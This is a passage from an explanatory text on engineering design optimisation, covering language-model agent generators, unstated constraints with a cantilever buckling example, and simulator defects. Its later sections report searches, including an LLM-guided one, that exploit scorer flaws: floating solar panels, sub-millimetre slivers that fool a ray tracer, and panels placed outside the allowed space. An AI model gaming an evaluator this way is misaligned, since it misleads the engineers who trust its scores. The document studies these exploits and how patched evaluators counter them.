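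Optimising a model's proposal can recover some of the lost performance. However, the optimiser uses only the stated score and constraints, so it can also remove useful features that the model copied from working designs.

### Language model agents

A language model agent can use more kinds of information than the other generators. It can read the task description, earlier candidates and detailed simulation results, and it produces the next candidate by editing code, a settings file or a CAD model. A surrounding program usually chooses which earlier candidates to include in the prompt, because the full history may be too long.

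In the energy problem, the agents were three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each edited a settings file, ran the simulator and recorded its reasons. A separate script kept the change if it produced a cheaper feasible design and otherwise restored the previous one. The agents had 50 simulations per run, compared with 300 for the other methods. The medians in the fourth column cover only the runs that came within 1% of the best design.

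| Generator | Simulations allowed | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there | Median final cost (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 300 | 0 of 10 | – | 4.053 |
| TPE | 300 | 0 of 10 | – | 3.596 |
| Evolution strategy | 300 | 5 of 10 | 192 | 3.557 |
| Agent, Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 | 3.526 |
| Agent, Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 | 3.526 |
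| Agent, Opus 5.5 | 50 | 10 of 10 | 18 | 3.526 |

The evolution strategy used the same starting design and the same rule for accepting changes as the agents, so Buonanno and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage to how they chose changes. An agent could resize the solar field and its inverter together, whereas the evolution strategy picked values at random. The agents also had a breakdown of the costs, which the other methods could not use. A file with prices and technical data made little difference. Opus found the best design in all ten runs with the file and in eight of ten without it.

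The agents were faster, but their designs were only slightly better. Their best design cost about 8000 euros less over 25 years than the evolution strategy's best, a difference of 0.23%, which the researchers consider small compared with the uncertainty in their assumptions. The agents also did not save money, because a simulation took only seven seconds while an agent run cost US$0.63 to US$2.26. They would save money if each simulation took hours. Two Sonnet runs got stuck with an oversized heat pump because the agent drew an early conclusion about its size and never retested it. The study covers one building and did not compare the agents with an exact solver, which can guarantee the best answer for problems with a suitable mathematical form.

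*Frontier-Eng* covers a wider range of problems, including trusses, robot controllers and optical devices. Nine language models each had 100 iterations per task. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. But GPT-5.4 had averaged 5.68 in an earlier run under the same protocol, so small differences in rank between models mean little.

In the benchmark's longer runs, GPT-OSS-120B worked on each task for 500 iterations. The chance of finding a new best design at iteration t fell roughly as 1/t, and the size of the k-th improvement fell roughly as 1/k. The median task had seven improvements. Most improvements came in the first 30 or so iterations, and designs improved very little after 50 to 100.

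The 1/t pattern could appear even if the agent learned nothing from its results. If every candidate were an independent random draw, the chance that number t was the best so far would also be 1/t, which would give six or seven improvements in 500 attempts. A second experiment, on ten tasks, is better evidence of learning. It divided 256 iterations among different numbers of separate runs. One long run scored best, at a normalised 1.00, while the best of sixteen short runs averaged 0.91. Independent draws would do equally well either way, so later proposals benefited from earlier ones.

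### What the parametrisation allows

A generator can propose only designs that the parametrisation can express, so the parametrisation acts as a constraint even if nobody intended it as one. In EngiBench's power-converter problem, a candidate sets ten values, but the order in which five switches turn on and off is fixed to a pattern chosen to avoid simulator failures. This excludes patterns that crash the simulator, but also any that would make a better converter.

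The same library includes a wing section outlined by 192 points. If a generator can place each point freely, the outline can have jumps and kinks that prevent the simulator from building a mesh. Felten and colleagues compared an ordinary GAN, a diffusion model and BézierGAN, which draws the outline as a smooth curve controlled by a smaller set of points. They trained each model ten times and tried to simulate 50 designs from each training run. Simulations failed for 30.4% of the GAN's designs, 3.4% of the diffusion model's and 1.4% of BézierGAN's.

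BézierGAN's parametrisation makes its shapes smooth, so the model did not have to learn smoothness from examples. The same parametrisation prevents it from proposing a deliberate notch or step, even where one would help. The diffusion model's low failure rate is less impressive because the model produced nearly the same wing section again and again. A generator that repeats one valid design never fails, but it gives an engineer no alternatives.

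A freer parametrisation lets the search reach better designs and more flawed ones. In the energy problem, the best design has 2000 m² of solar panels, the largest area the settings allow. There was no separate constraint on roof area, so only this upper limit kept the solar field from growing. With a higher limit, the search might have found a cheaper system or one that does not fit on the building.

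The generators could also set the efficiency of components such as the battery, and in the best design every efficiency is at its maximum. In the cost model, a more efficient component costs no more, so there was no reason to choose a less efficient one. Fixing each efficiency at the value of a real product would prevent this, but the search could then no longer test whether a better and more expensive product was worth buying.

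## Constraints that nobody wrote down

In the Naples energy study, nobody stated a roof-area constraint, but an upper limit on solar panels had the same effect. Often no other limit makes up for a missing requirement. Some violations then crash the simulator, which at least shows the engineer that something is wrong, but others produce an ordinary result with a good score.

### Four questions about a constraint

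*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints by four questions. The answers affect how a search should handle each constraint.

The first is whether a program can measure how close a design is to the limit. The stent's lumen limit is *quantifiable* because the simulation returns a diameter in millimetres. If a simulator reports only whether a device draws more than 100 W, the limit is *nonquantifiable*. A search can fit a surrogate to measured distances and approach the limit gradually, but a yes-or-no result only sorts designs into passes and failures. Some constraints can be measured on only one side of the limit. If a program stops every simulation after ten seconds, it can measure how much time a successful run had left but not how long a failed one would have taken.

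A constraint is *relaxable* if the simulator still gives meaningful results when a design breaks it. A bracket over its weight limit still has a valid stress analysis, so the search may pass through overweight designs as long as the final one is light enough. Le Digabel and Wild's example of an *unrelaxable* constraint comes from groundwater engineering. If a simulator can model wells that extract water but not wells that inject it, a negative extraction rate gives a meaningless result, so every candidate's extraction rates must be zero or higher.

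The third question is whether checking the constraint requires a simulation. The metal limit is *a priori* because the agent that redesigned the stent could calculate the volume of metal from the CAD model. The lumen limit is *simulation-based*, and checking it took two hours. A search can save much of its simulation budget by checking unrelaxable a priori constraints first.

Finally, a constraint is *known* if the problem statement includes it and *hidden* if the solver has no explicit information about it. Suppose a simulator takes the logarithm of a pipe's diameter. If the problem statement says that the diameter must be positive, the constraint is known and a program can check it immediately. Otherwise, the constraint is hidden and is revealed when a run with a zero or negative diameter fails. Similarly, an error code indicates a known constraint if the manual explains the code, and a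 hidden one if it doesn't.

The first three questions divide known constraints into eight classes. Hidden constraints form a single ninth class because they are always nonquantifiable, unrelaxable and simulation-based. Nobody can measure the distance to an unidentified limit, and only a simulation can reveal that the limit exists. Le Digabel and Wild also argue that a hidden constraint cannot be relaxable, because if the outputs stayed meaningful when a design broke it, nothing would reveal the violation.

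That last argument leaves implicit constraints outside the taxonomy. A simulation that leaves out crimping still gives meaningful strains for a stent that is too stiff to crimp. The problem statement omits the requirement that the stent can be crimped, but violating it doesn't make the simulation fail, so the requirement fits none of the nine classes.

### Failed runs and silent violations

Hidden constraints are common in engineering simulations. *srMO-BO-3GP* (Tran, Eldred and colleagues, 2020) mentions meshes that cannot be built and calculations that diverge. *solar* (Andrés-Thió, Audet and colleagues, 2024) cites a helicopter rotor blade for which about 60% of vibration simulations returned no value. *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues, 2025) studies a jet engine problem with a 50% failure rate, and cites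 rates of up to 60% for a wing and 82% for a wing section. A failed run can take as long as a successful one, or longer.

*Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) calls the hidden constraint the worst kind, since it essentially means working with faulty software. That view is reasonable for someone who writes search algorithms, but for an engineer who has to build the result, a failed run usefully shows where not to look. An evolutionary method can rank failed designs last. Surrogates are harder to adapt because a program cannot fit them to missing values, and if it discards the failures, the search may keep proposing the same failing design. Bussemaker and colleagues got the best results by training a second model to predict whether a design would run, then testing only designs with a high enough predicted chance of running. They used this method to solve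 the jet engine problem, on which earlier Bayesian optimisers had failed.

A design that breaks an implicit constraint receives an ordinary score, with nothing to flag the violation. If the score is high, the search generates more designs like it, through the same mechanism that steers it away from crashes.

The boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp. Le Digabel and Wild concede that a violation of a hidden constraint may go unnoticed, and the earliest use of the term they know of, from 1967, concerns such a case. Avriel and Wilde were optimising a condenser with equations that hold only above a certain Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is likely to be. The equations gave a normal answer at any value, so somebody had to check the Reynolds number afterwards. Usage still varies, and *Generative Models for Anomaly Detection and Design-Space Dimensionality Reduction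 in Shape Optimization* (2023) applies the term to geometric limits that the optimiser checks before it runs the simulator, which Le Digabel and Wild would class as known constraints.

### Why requirements go unstated

Some requirements are too obvious for anyone to mention. Dynamo's *Constraints*, a page from a guide to design software, gives the example of a search for a table design with no constraints. The result could be three metres high and balance on the point of a single leg. A customer who orders a table from a carpenter doesn't have to rule this out, because the carpenter already knows what tables are for.

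People who make things know other requirements from their work and apply them when they see a drawing, often without ever having written them down. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023) names materials and manufacturing limits among the common sources of design constraints. Machinists know that a round cutter cannot leave a sharp inside corner, and welders know how much space a torch needs. Topology optimisation makes designs more likely to break these unwritten requirements, since it may leave a sealed cavity inside a metal part. If the part is printed from metal powder, loose powder stays trapped inside, and an inspector cannot get a camera or crack-detecting dye to the cavity's surface.

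Assembly requirements often depend on more than one component. A robot's motor may have the right power and its wheel the right diameter, but the motor's shaft must also fit the wheel. If it doesn't, someone who checks the components one at a time will not notice, because neither is wrong by itself. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) gives a missing limit on shaft diameter as an example of what a designer may have to add to a model.

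A requirement may also be another department's concern. According to a thesis from TU Wien, engineers sometimes have to reject optimised designs that are physically reasonable but do not fit the economic and financial constraints. A case study of an engineering consultancy, summarised in *Sample records for engineering design constraints*, draws on interviews with 27 people about what limits the use in design projects of knowledge from ergonomists, who study how people use and handle equipment. The main themes included the pressure to maximise project revenue and the question of who pays for ergonomists' services. A requirement is unlikely to reach the evaluator if nobody pays for the time of the person who knows about it.

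Maintenance is a common example of such a concern. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago after an engine and the pylon joining it to the wing tore off during take-off. Weeks earlier, mechanics had damaged the pylon's attachment while removing the engine and pylon together with a badly positioned forklift. The manufacturer's procedure was to remove them separately, which took longer. US accident investigators blamed the maintenance damage, but also listed the attachment's vulnerability to such damage as a contributing cause. A strength calculation for flight loads would not account for damage done during maintenance.

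Sometimes nobody knows about a failure mode until it happens. Engineers then add it to the list of things to check, which is one reason the lists for mature products are long. A new kind of product has no history of failures to draw on. *Structural Tailoring of Engine Blades (STAEBL) User's Manual* (Brown, 1985) describes a NASA program for a mature product, jet engine blades. The program minimises their weight or cost and checks stress, vibration, flutter (a self-sustaining oscillation driven by the airflow) and damage from foreign objects.

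The remaining requirements are known but hard to put into numbers. An engineer may want a handle to feel secure or a machine to be easy to clean, but have no formula for either. Other requirements have a formula but lack a value. For example, friction and losses in a robot's drivetrain may have to be measured on the actual system, as Wilhelm and colleagues point out, and a model that leaves them out in effect sets them to zero.

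### A cantilever with one constraint missing

The effect of leaving out a constraint is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. One example is an aluminium cantilever, a bar fixed at one end and free at the other. It is 1 m long, has a rectangular cross-section of depth h and thickness b, and carries 1000 N at its free end, about the weight of 100 kg. The goal is to minimise the bar's weight, and therefore its cross-sectional area A = bh. The only stated constraint is that bending stress must not exceed 200 MPa.

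The bending moment is greatest at the fixed end, where M = 1000 N·m, and the highest stress there is

σ = 6M/(bh²).

Setting σ to 200 MPa gives bh² = 3 × 10⁻⁵ m³, so the area is

A = 3 × 10⁻⁵/h.

The area keeps falling as the bar gets deeper, with no minimum. A bar 50 mm deep must be 12 mm thick, for an area of 600 mm². A bar 100 mm deep needs to be only 3 mm thick, which halves the area to 300 mm².

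However, a deep, thin bar can fail by lateral-torsional buckling, in which it bends sideways and twists. A plastic ruler held on edge does this when someone presses down on its free end. Virgin and Harvey, in *A lateral-torsional buckling demonstration model using 3D printing*, give the load at which it starts as

F = 4.013√(E·I·G·J)/L².

Here E is the material's stiffness in stretching, about 70 GPa for aluminium, and G is its stiffness in shear, about 26 GPa. The shape enters through I = hb³/12, which governs sideways bending, and J = hb³/3, which governs twisting. For a bar that is 1 m long, this gives F ≈ 2.85 × 10¹⁰ × hb³, in newtons with h and b in metres. For bars exactly at the stress limit, b = 3 × 10⁻⁵/h², so

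F ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁴/h⁵.

Doubling the depth therefore halves the weight but divides the buckling load by 32. The 50 × 12 mm bar buckles at about 2465 N, comfortably above the load it must carry. The 100 × 3 mm bar buckles at about 77 N, less than a tenth of that load.

The formula agrees closely with a more detailed calculation. Ansys' *Lateral Torsional Buckling of an Elastic Cantilever Subjected to Transverse End Load*, a test case for simulation software, uses a thin strip for which the formula gives 0.0189 in the test's units and finite-element analysis gives 0.01899. The formula matches physical bars less closely. Virgin and Harvey printed a plastic strip 200 mm long, 20 mm deep and 1 mm thick. The formula predicts that it will buckle at 0.423 N, but they estimated about 0.49 N from their measurements. They note that printed walls tended to be slightly thicker than drawn. Since the buckling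 load depends on the cube of the thickness, an extra 5% would be enough to explain the difference.

If the problem also requires a buckling load of at least 1000 N, the lightest bar is 59.9 mm deep and 8.36 mm thick, with an area of 501 mm². This bar is at both the stress limit and the buckling limit. To avoid buckling, a deeper bar would have to be thicker than the stress limit requires. A shallower bar would have to be thicker than 8.36 mm to stay within the stress limit. The table shows how the best design changes with the stated constraints. Its deflections assume that the bar does not buckle.

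| Stated constraints | Best depth × thickness (mm) | Area (mm²) | Stress (MPa) | Buckling load (N) | Deflection at free end (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | None, area falls without end | – | – | – | – |
| Stress, thickness at least 1 mm | 173 × 1 | 173 | 200 | 5 | 11 |
| Stress, thickness at least 3 mm | 100 × 3 | 300 | 200 | 77 | 19 |
| Stress, buckling | 59.9 × 8.36 | 501 | 200 | 1000 | 32 |
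| Stress, buckling, deflection at most 10 mm | 92.4 × 7.24 | 669 | 97 | 1000 | 10 |

### Why the best design lies on a limit

A constraint is *active* when the design sits exactly at its limit. Every design in the table has two active constraints. *Design Optimized* explains that the best designs often lie on the boundary of what is allowed because the objective is often monotonic, so it keeps improving as a value moves in one direction. Removing material always reduces weight, for example, so only a constraint can stop the search from removing more. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) describes the lightest acceptable wing as the last one before the wing breaks.

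If an active constraint is missing, the search continues until it reaches another stated limit. In the table, that limit is a minimum thickness, which might have come from a supplier's catalogue and be unrelated to strength. The search also passes any other unstated limit on the way, which is how the 100 × 3 mm bar crossed the buckling limit.

Leaving out a constraint does no harm if the best design would satisfy it anyway. This helps explain why experienced engineers can leave so much unwritten. If an engineer habitually uses stocky bars like the 50 × 12 mm one, which buckles at about two and a half times the actual load, a forgotten buckling check makes no difference. An optimiser removes that spare margin to save weight, so the forgotten check then matters.

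Engineers can find some missing constraints before running anything. Papalambros and Wilde, in *Model Boundedness*, recommend checking whether the constraints keep every variable from shrinking to zero or growing without limit. In the cantilever problem, area increases with both depth and thickness, and the stress limit prevents either from shrinking to zero while the other stays fixed. But the stress limit must be active, and using it to eliminate the thickness leaves A = 3 × 10⁻⁵/h. This expression keeps falling as h grows, and no constraint limits h from above, so the model must be missing one. Williams (1994) notes in *Activity Analysis* that the method began as a way for modellers to identify such ill-posed problems.

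With a minimum thickness of 1 mm, the problem passes the check because it has a definite best design, but that design buckles under 5 N. Engineers routinely put upper and lower bounds on every variable, partly because many search methods need them, and these bounds can hide the symptom of a missing constraint. When a search ends with a variable at an arbitrary bound, it is therefore worth checking whether a constraint may be missing.

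### Adding constraints after a bad result

Engineers can argue that they do not need to foresee every constraint, because the outer loop that Martins and Ning describe lets them revise the problem statement after each search. This spares them from modelling requirements that never become active, and once someone states a constraint, it stays in the evaluator.

Wilhelm and colleagues measured how much such revisions can change a result. The task was to choose seven components, one of each type, for a small line-following robot from more than 2 × 10¹³ combinations. A language model, GPT-5.5, drafted the equations and constraints, and a designer revised them in several rounds. For each version, a conventional solver found the designs with the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload. The fifth version produced 43 such designs, 19 of which broke at least one constraint in the final version.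 The other 24 were feasible, but for each, the final version produced a design that was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The revisions included adding drag at the robot's rear contact point, using more cautious values for measured constants, and making corrections based on observations of physical systems.

By the ninth version, 22 of 32 designs (69%) satisfied the final constraints, up from 56%. But these percentages show only how far earlier versions differed from the final one, which could itself be wrong. The final version had 61 constraints for a choice of seven components. An expert had written a separate model of the same robot, and only 7 of the 34 best designs from the final version satisfied the expert's constraints. Of the expert's 69 designs, 29 satisfied the final version's constraints, and missing data left 6 more undecided. The two models disagreed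 most about how long the battery would last. The final version allowed for efficiency losses and assumed that only part of the listed energy was usable, while the expert's model counted all of it. Both models are careful attempts to write down the same requirements, and the comparison does not show which is closer to a working robot.

Leaving the unwritten requirements to the language model did not work either. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to pick components directly for the line-following robot and for a quadcopter, without the explicit constraints. Of its 30 designs, at least 23 broke a constraint, and the other seven lacked data needed for a full check. *Prompt-to-Parts* (2025), which uses language models to generate assemblies of parts, puts such constraints into coded checks instead of relying on the model's implicit knowledge, so people can inspect and correct them without retraining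 the model.

Adding constraints afterwards works when the engineer can see the violation and another cycle is quick. Both hold for the 173 × 1 mm strip, which looks absurd and takes almost no time to recalculate. But the engineer still has to identify why the strip would fail. Someone who objects only that it is too thin might set a minimum thickness of 3 mm. The search would then return the 100 × 3 mm bar, which still buckles under a small fraction of its load but is harder to recognise as wrong because it looks like ordinary bar stock.

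Adding a buckling constraint still leaves other requirements unstated. The new optimum has no safety margin, and its buckling formula assumes that the load acts at the middle of the cross-section. If the load rests on the bar's top edge, Virgin and Harvey's formula for an off-centre load puts buckling at about 975 N, so the bar fails. The free end also sinks by 32 mm, which may be too much. A deflection limit of 10 mm raises the area to 669 mm², more than that of the stocky bar an engineer might have drawn at the start. The stress limit, the only constraint in the original problem, is then no longer active.

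Knowing the cause can also suggest a better parametrisation. Virgin and Harvey turned their plastic strip into an I-beam by adding narrow flanges to the top and bottom. This used about 40% more material but raised the simulated buckling load from 0.441 N to 1.87 N. A search that can change only a rectangle's depth and thickness cannot find that design, even if its evaluator includes an accurate buckling limit.

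The cycle is much slower when simulations take a long time to run. Adding a constraint after the agent's run on the stent could take another day and a half of computing, and only the separate, more detailed model showed the higher crimping force. Problems with wear, corrosion or maintenance may take years to appear. By then the manufacturer may have sold thousands of copies of the design, and stating the missing constraint will improve only the next design.

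## What simulators leave out, and how search finds it

Even when a constraint is stated, the check is only as reliable as the simulator that performs it. All simulators simplify, and most simplifications do little harm when an engineer tests ordinary designs. But a search moves towards any design that scores well, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong about them.

### Three kinds of defect

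*Missing physics* is an effect that the simulator does not model at all, such as crimping in the reduced stent model. More computing power does not help, because the model's equations do not contain the effect.

*Numerical error* is the gap between the exact solution of the simulator's equations and the approximate one the program calculates. It comes from the size of the elements and time steps, and from the limited number of digits the program stores. Engineers can often detect it by simulating the design again with smaller elements or steps. If the result changes a lot, the first one was unreliable.

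A *validity limit* is the edge of the range in which the equations or the data hold. Programs often continue past it without a warning, as happened in the condenser problem of 1967 and in Tosca's run on the stent. Many structural simulations assume small deformations, so they predict that ten times the load moves a part ten times as far, even if the real part would have folded well before reaching that load. Surrogates have a similar limit at the edge of their training data. A program can often check such limits if somebody adds the check, for instance by comparing the largest strain in a part with the largest strain in the material tests.

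### Why optimised designs run into defects

Suppose a simulator badly overrates one design in a million. A thousand random candidates have only a 0.1% chance of including such a design, so an engineer who samples at random will probably never notice the problem. An optimiser can find the overrated design much sooner if the designs around it also score slightly too high, because each improvement then leads closer to it. The search abandons designs that the simulator underrates, so the errors left in a winning design tend to be ones that raise its score.

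A simulator that has been accurate on past designs can still be wrong about new ones. Engineers compare simulations with measurements of real parts, and developers correct the errors they find. Errors that affect only bizarre shapes can remain for years because nobody simulates those shapes until a search proposes them.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) presents 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, including programs that broke limits their developers had thought secure. The accounts show how varied such behaviour is, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because researchers rarely report runs in which nothing odd happened.

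### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

Early topology optimisation programs often returned parts with checkerboard patches of solid and empty elements. Díaz and Sigmund showed in 1995 that the simulation overestimated the stiffness of these patches. Researchers had once believed the patches were some kind of optimal microstructure, according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998).

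The error comes from the way simple finite elements connect. For each four-cornered element, the simulation calculates the movement of the corners and interpolates the movement in between. Neighbouring elements exchange forces only at the corners they share. Two solid squares in a checkerboard touch at a single corner, which the simulation treats as a complete connection. In real material, a contact of zero width cannot carry a load, so the patch would fall apart.

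A short calculation gives the size of the error. In a large checkerboard of solid and empty elements, each corner joins two solid elements on one diagonal and two empty ones on the other. When the checkerboard is stretched evenly, each pair pulls on the corner with equal and opposite forces. These forces balance, so every element stretches by the same amount. The solid half of the checkerboard stores as much energy as it would inside a solid block, and the empty half stores practically none, so the calculated stiffness is half that of solid material in every direction.

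Spreading the same amount of material evenly would give each element a density of one half. Under the usual cube rule, the patch would then have an eighth of the solid's stiffness. The checkerboard appears to have half the solid's stiffness, four times as much for the same weight, so the optimiser fills parts of the design with it. Parallel bars really can have half the stiffness of solid material, but only along their length.

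A random search would hardly ever reveal the checkerboard error. A patch of ten by ten elements has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements of solid and empty squares, and only two of them are checkerboards. A gradient-based optimiser routinely produces checkerboards because it can adjust each element separately in the direction that seems to add stiffness.

One remedy for checkerboards is to use elements with eight or nine nodes, which model deformation in more detail. Sigmund and Petersson report that these mostly prevent checkerboards in Bendsøe and Kikuchi's method. In programs that use a power of the density, they work only if the power is low enough, below 2.29 in one example, and the usual power is 3. They also take much more computing time. Another remedy is to smooth the final picture, but Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the cause. Many commercial programs smooth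 their pictures automatically, so an engineer may see a clean shape whose calculated stiffness still depends on a checkerboard.

Sigmund's filter changes the search itself. If f is the quantity to minimise and ρₖ is the density of element k, the filter replaces the derivative ∂f/∂ρₖ with a weighted average over nearby elements:

(1/(ρₖ Σᵢ Hᵢ)) Σᵢ Hᵢ ρᵢ (∂f/∂ρᵢ), with Hᵢ = r − dist(k, i).

The sums include every element i whose centre is less than r from the centre of element k. With r equal to 1.5 element widths, an element has a weight of 1.5 in its own average, each neighbour across an edge has 0.5, and each diagonal neighbour has about 0.09. In a checkerboard, solid elements then make up 48% of the weight around a solid element and 52% around an empty one, so the averages are almost equal. Each average is then divided by ρₖ, which the program keeps slightly above zero in empty elements.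 This greatly increases the estimated benefit of adding material to them, so the optimiser fills them in and the checkerboard disappears.

The filter also helps with a problem unrelated to simulator error. Replacing one large hole with several small ones generally makes a structure stiffer for the same weight, so the original problem has no best design. When Sigmund and Petersson solved a beam problem with 5400 elements instead of 600, they got a more intricate structure rather than the same structure in finer detail. The filter removes details smaller than r, so an engineer can choose r to match the thinnest bar a machine can make. Its weakness is that the optimiser no longer follows the true derivatives. When Sigmund and Petersson wrote their survey, nobody had proved that the filtered problem has a solution, although the filter worked well in practice.

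### Hinges at a single point

Contact at a single corner causes a different error in *compliant mechanisms*, which move by bending instead of turning on joints. They are useful in microscopic machines, where reliable pins and hinges are hard to make. *Sparse monolithic compliant mechanisms using continuum structural topology optimization* (Rahmatalla and Swan, 2005) shows two optimised versions of a force inverter, whose output moves in the opposite direction to the force on its input. Both contain several points around which almost rigid pieces of material rotate.

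The score rises with movement at the output, and a single shared corner is an ideal joint in the simulation. It transmits force between two solid pieces but hardly resists their rotation. A real connection needs some width to carry the force, and material of any width resists bending and may break if it bends too far. Rahmatalla and Swan question whether designs with such hinges are useful at small scales, since the mechanism would need the joints that engineers wanted to avoid.

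Some earlier researchers replaced each hinge with a thin neck of material in a second design stage. Others tried limiting the distortion energy around the hinges, which failed, or the rotation of neighbouring pieces of material, which partly worked. *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges* (Poulsen, 2002) proposes a single constraint that rules out both patterns. The constraint takes little computation, and its limit is easy to choose because the ideal value is zero.

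Rahmatalla and Swan change the loads instead. During the search, they attach stiff artificial springs to the input and output. Making the springs stiffer makes the optimised material more continuous, until the hinges disappear. They then remove the springs and adjust the amount of material until the mechanism moves the required distance against the real workpiece. This second stage allows for large deformations, so it also addresses the limited validity of the small-deformation model used in the search.

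### Floating solar panels and invisible slivers

Language models that write designs as code can exploit the same kinds of defect. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, encountered both missing physics and numerical error while designing solar collectors for a flat roof. A horizontal panel works poorly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, it captures only about a third of the direct sunlight it would capture facing the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues proposed three-dimensional structures in which some panels face the sun at any time of day, including an open cube with solar cells on its floor and four walls.

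Brenner and colleagues first had Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reproduce the 2012 results from the original code. They corrected several small errors it found, including one in the calculation for reflected light. They then used the code as the simulator for Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a search system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Each candidate was a program that generated a list of triangular panels.

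The simulator divides every panel into small cells. At six-minute intervals between sunrise and sunset, it traces a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun and treats the cell as shaded if another panel blocks the line. It then calculates how much light enters the cell at that angle and follows the reflected light for one bounce. The score is the energy collected over the day.

The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. The simulator calculated light and shade but not weight, so a design could omit supporting panels without penalty and avoid the shadows they would have cast. The researchers also mention designs that avoided shading by placing panels outside the permitted space.

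Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed a check for them. The program starts from the panels that touch the ground, moves to every panel that shares a corner with one it has already reached, and continues until it can reach no more. If any panels are left over, the design receives a large penalty. This check stands in for a structural simulation and takes less computation, but it passes a large panel that hangs from another by a single corner, which would be as weak as the corner contacts in a checkerboard.

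When the researchers ran the search again, it found another flaw. The new designs contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels, with gaps so small that the ray tracer failed to register some panels as obstacles. Those panels cast no shadow, so the panels behind them collected the same light again. The floating panels were possible because the simulator didn't model weight, while the slivers exploited an error in how it calculated shadows.

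The researchers added penalties for overlapping panels and stricter limits on where panels could go. Their general procedure is to run the search, check the best designs for violations of physics, have Antigravity patch the simulator or the score, and run the search again. A human expert and the agent checked the designs together. The procedure can remove only the exploits that the expert or the agent recognises, and an exploit that adds a few percent is much harder to recognise than a floating roof.

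### What the patched search found

The researchers ran the patched search with three limits on total panel area, each a multiple of the flat panel's area. The table lists the main designs. The paper gives the structures' sizes in metres but their energy in milliwatt-hours. These scales are inconsistent, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values.

| Design | Limit on panel area | Energy in one day (mW·h) | Relative to flat panel |
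|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1× | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3× | 1837.8 | 1.82 |
| High table | 3× | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (2012) | 5× | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central wall | 5× | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | 20× | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

The best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel, so a large part of the original fourfold figure came from exploits. It collected 2.9% more than the open cube with the same panel area. Brenner and colleagues do not report how much the results change with smaller cells or shorter time steps, so it is hard to tell whether this gain is larger than the remaining numerical error. The high table is a clearer improvement, because it collected 89% as much energy as the open cube with 40% less panel area.

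The tilted waffle performed slightly worse than the cavity, even though it could use four times the panel area. The researchers think this may indicate a physical ceiling, because closely packed panels shade one another. A simpler possibility is that the search missed the best design. The larger area limit also permits the cavity, so the best design under that limit must be at least as good.

The score counts only direct sunlight in Boston on 21 June. It leaves out light scattered by clouds and sky, and all other days of the year. The waffle's partitions tilt 19° to the south, which matches the noon sun's angle from overhead on that date, but in late December that angle is about 66°. The simulator also leaves out wind loads, cost, and the electrical losses that occur when connected panels receive different amounts of light. Those losses are likely to matter in structures that shade themselves.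 Each square metre of panel in the cavity design produces only about 46% as much energy as a square metre of the flat panel, so the design makes sense only where roof space is scarcer than panels.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

One way to avoid simulator defects is to test every candidate on real hardware, as Rechenberg did with his folding plate. Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did this with electronic circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a ten-by-ten corner of the chip's cells, without a clock or any outside components. This is difficult because each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while a cycle of either tone lasts at least a tenth of a millisecond.

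A candidate was a string of 1800 bits that configured the cells. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 candidates and tested each one on the chip with ten half-second bursts of sound. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4100 generations, the circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing their outputs one at a time, leaving each fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that treats the cells as ideal logic gates would include neither effect, so a search using it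 could not have found this circuit.

The physical test left out no physics, but it covered only one part of one chip in one laboratory's conditions. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range it was exposed to during evolution. It began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and again when he opened the windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

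The experiment used only one chip, but Thompson expected other chips to cause similar trouble because their electrical properties vary slightly. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would then score well only if it worked on all of them, so the evaluator would include the previously unstated requirement that a circuit work on any chip of its type.

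### Adding noise to whatever the simulator gets wrong

Simulations can use variation in the same way. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, developed a method for evolving robot controllers in simulation that must then work on a real robot. He separates the realistic features that the controller needs from everything else, which he treats as artifacts of the simulation. Each evaluation consists of several trials, and the artifacts change at random between trials, so only controllers that ignore them score well consistently. The realistic features also vary, but by less, because the simulation reproduces them imperfectly.

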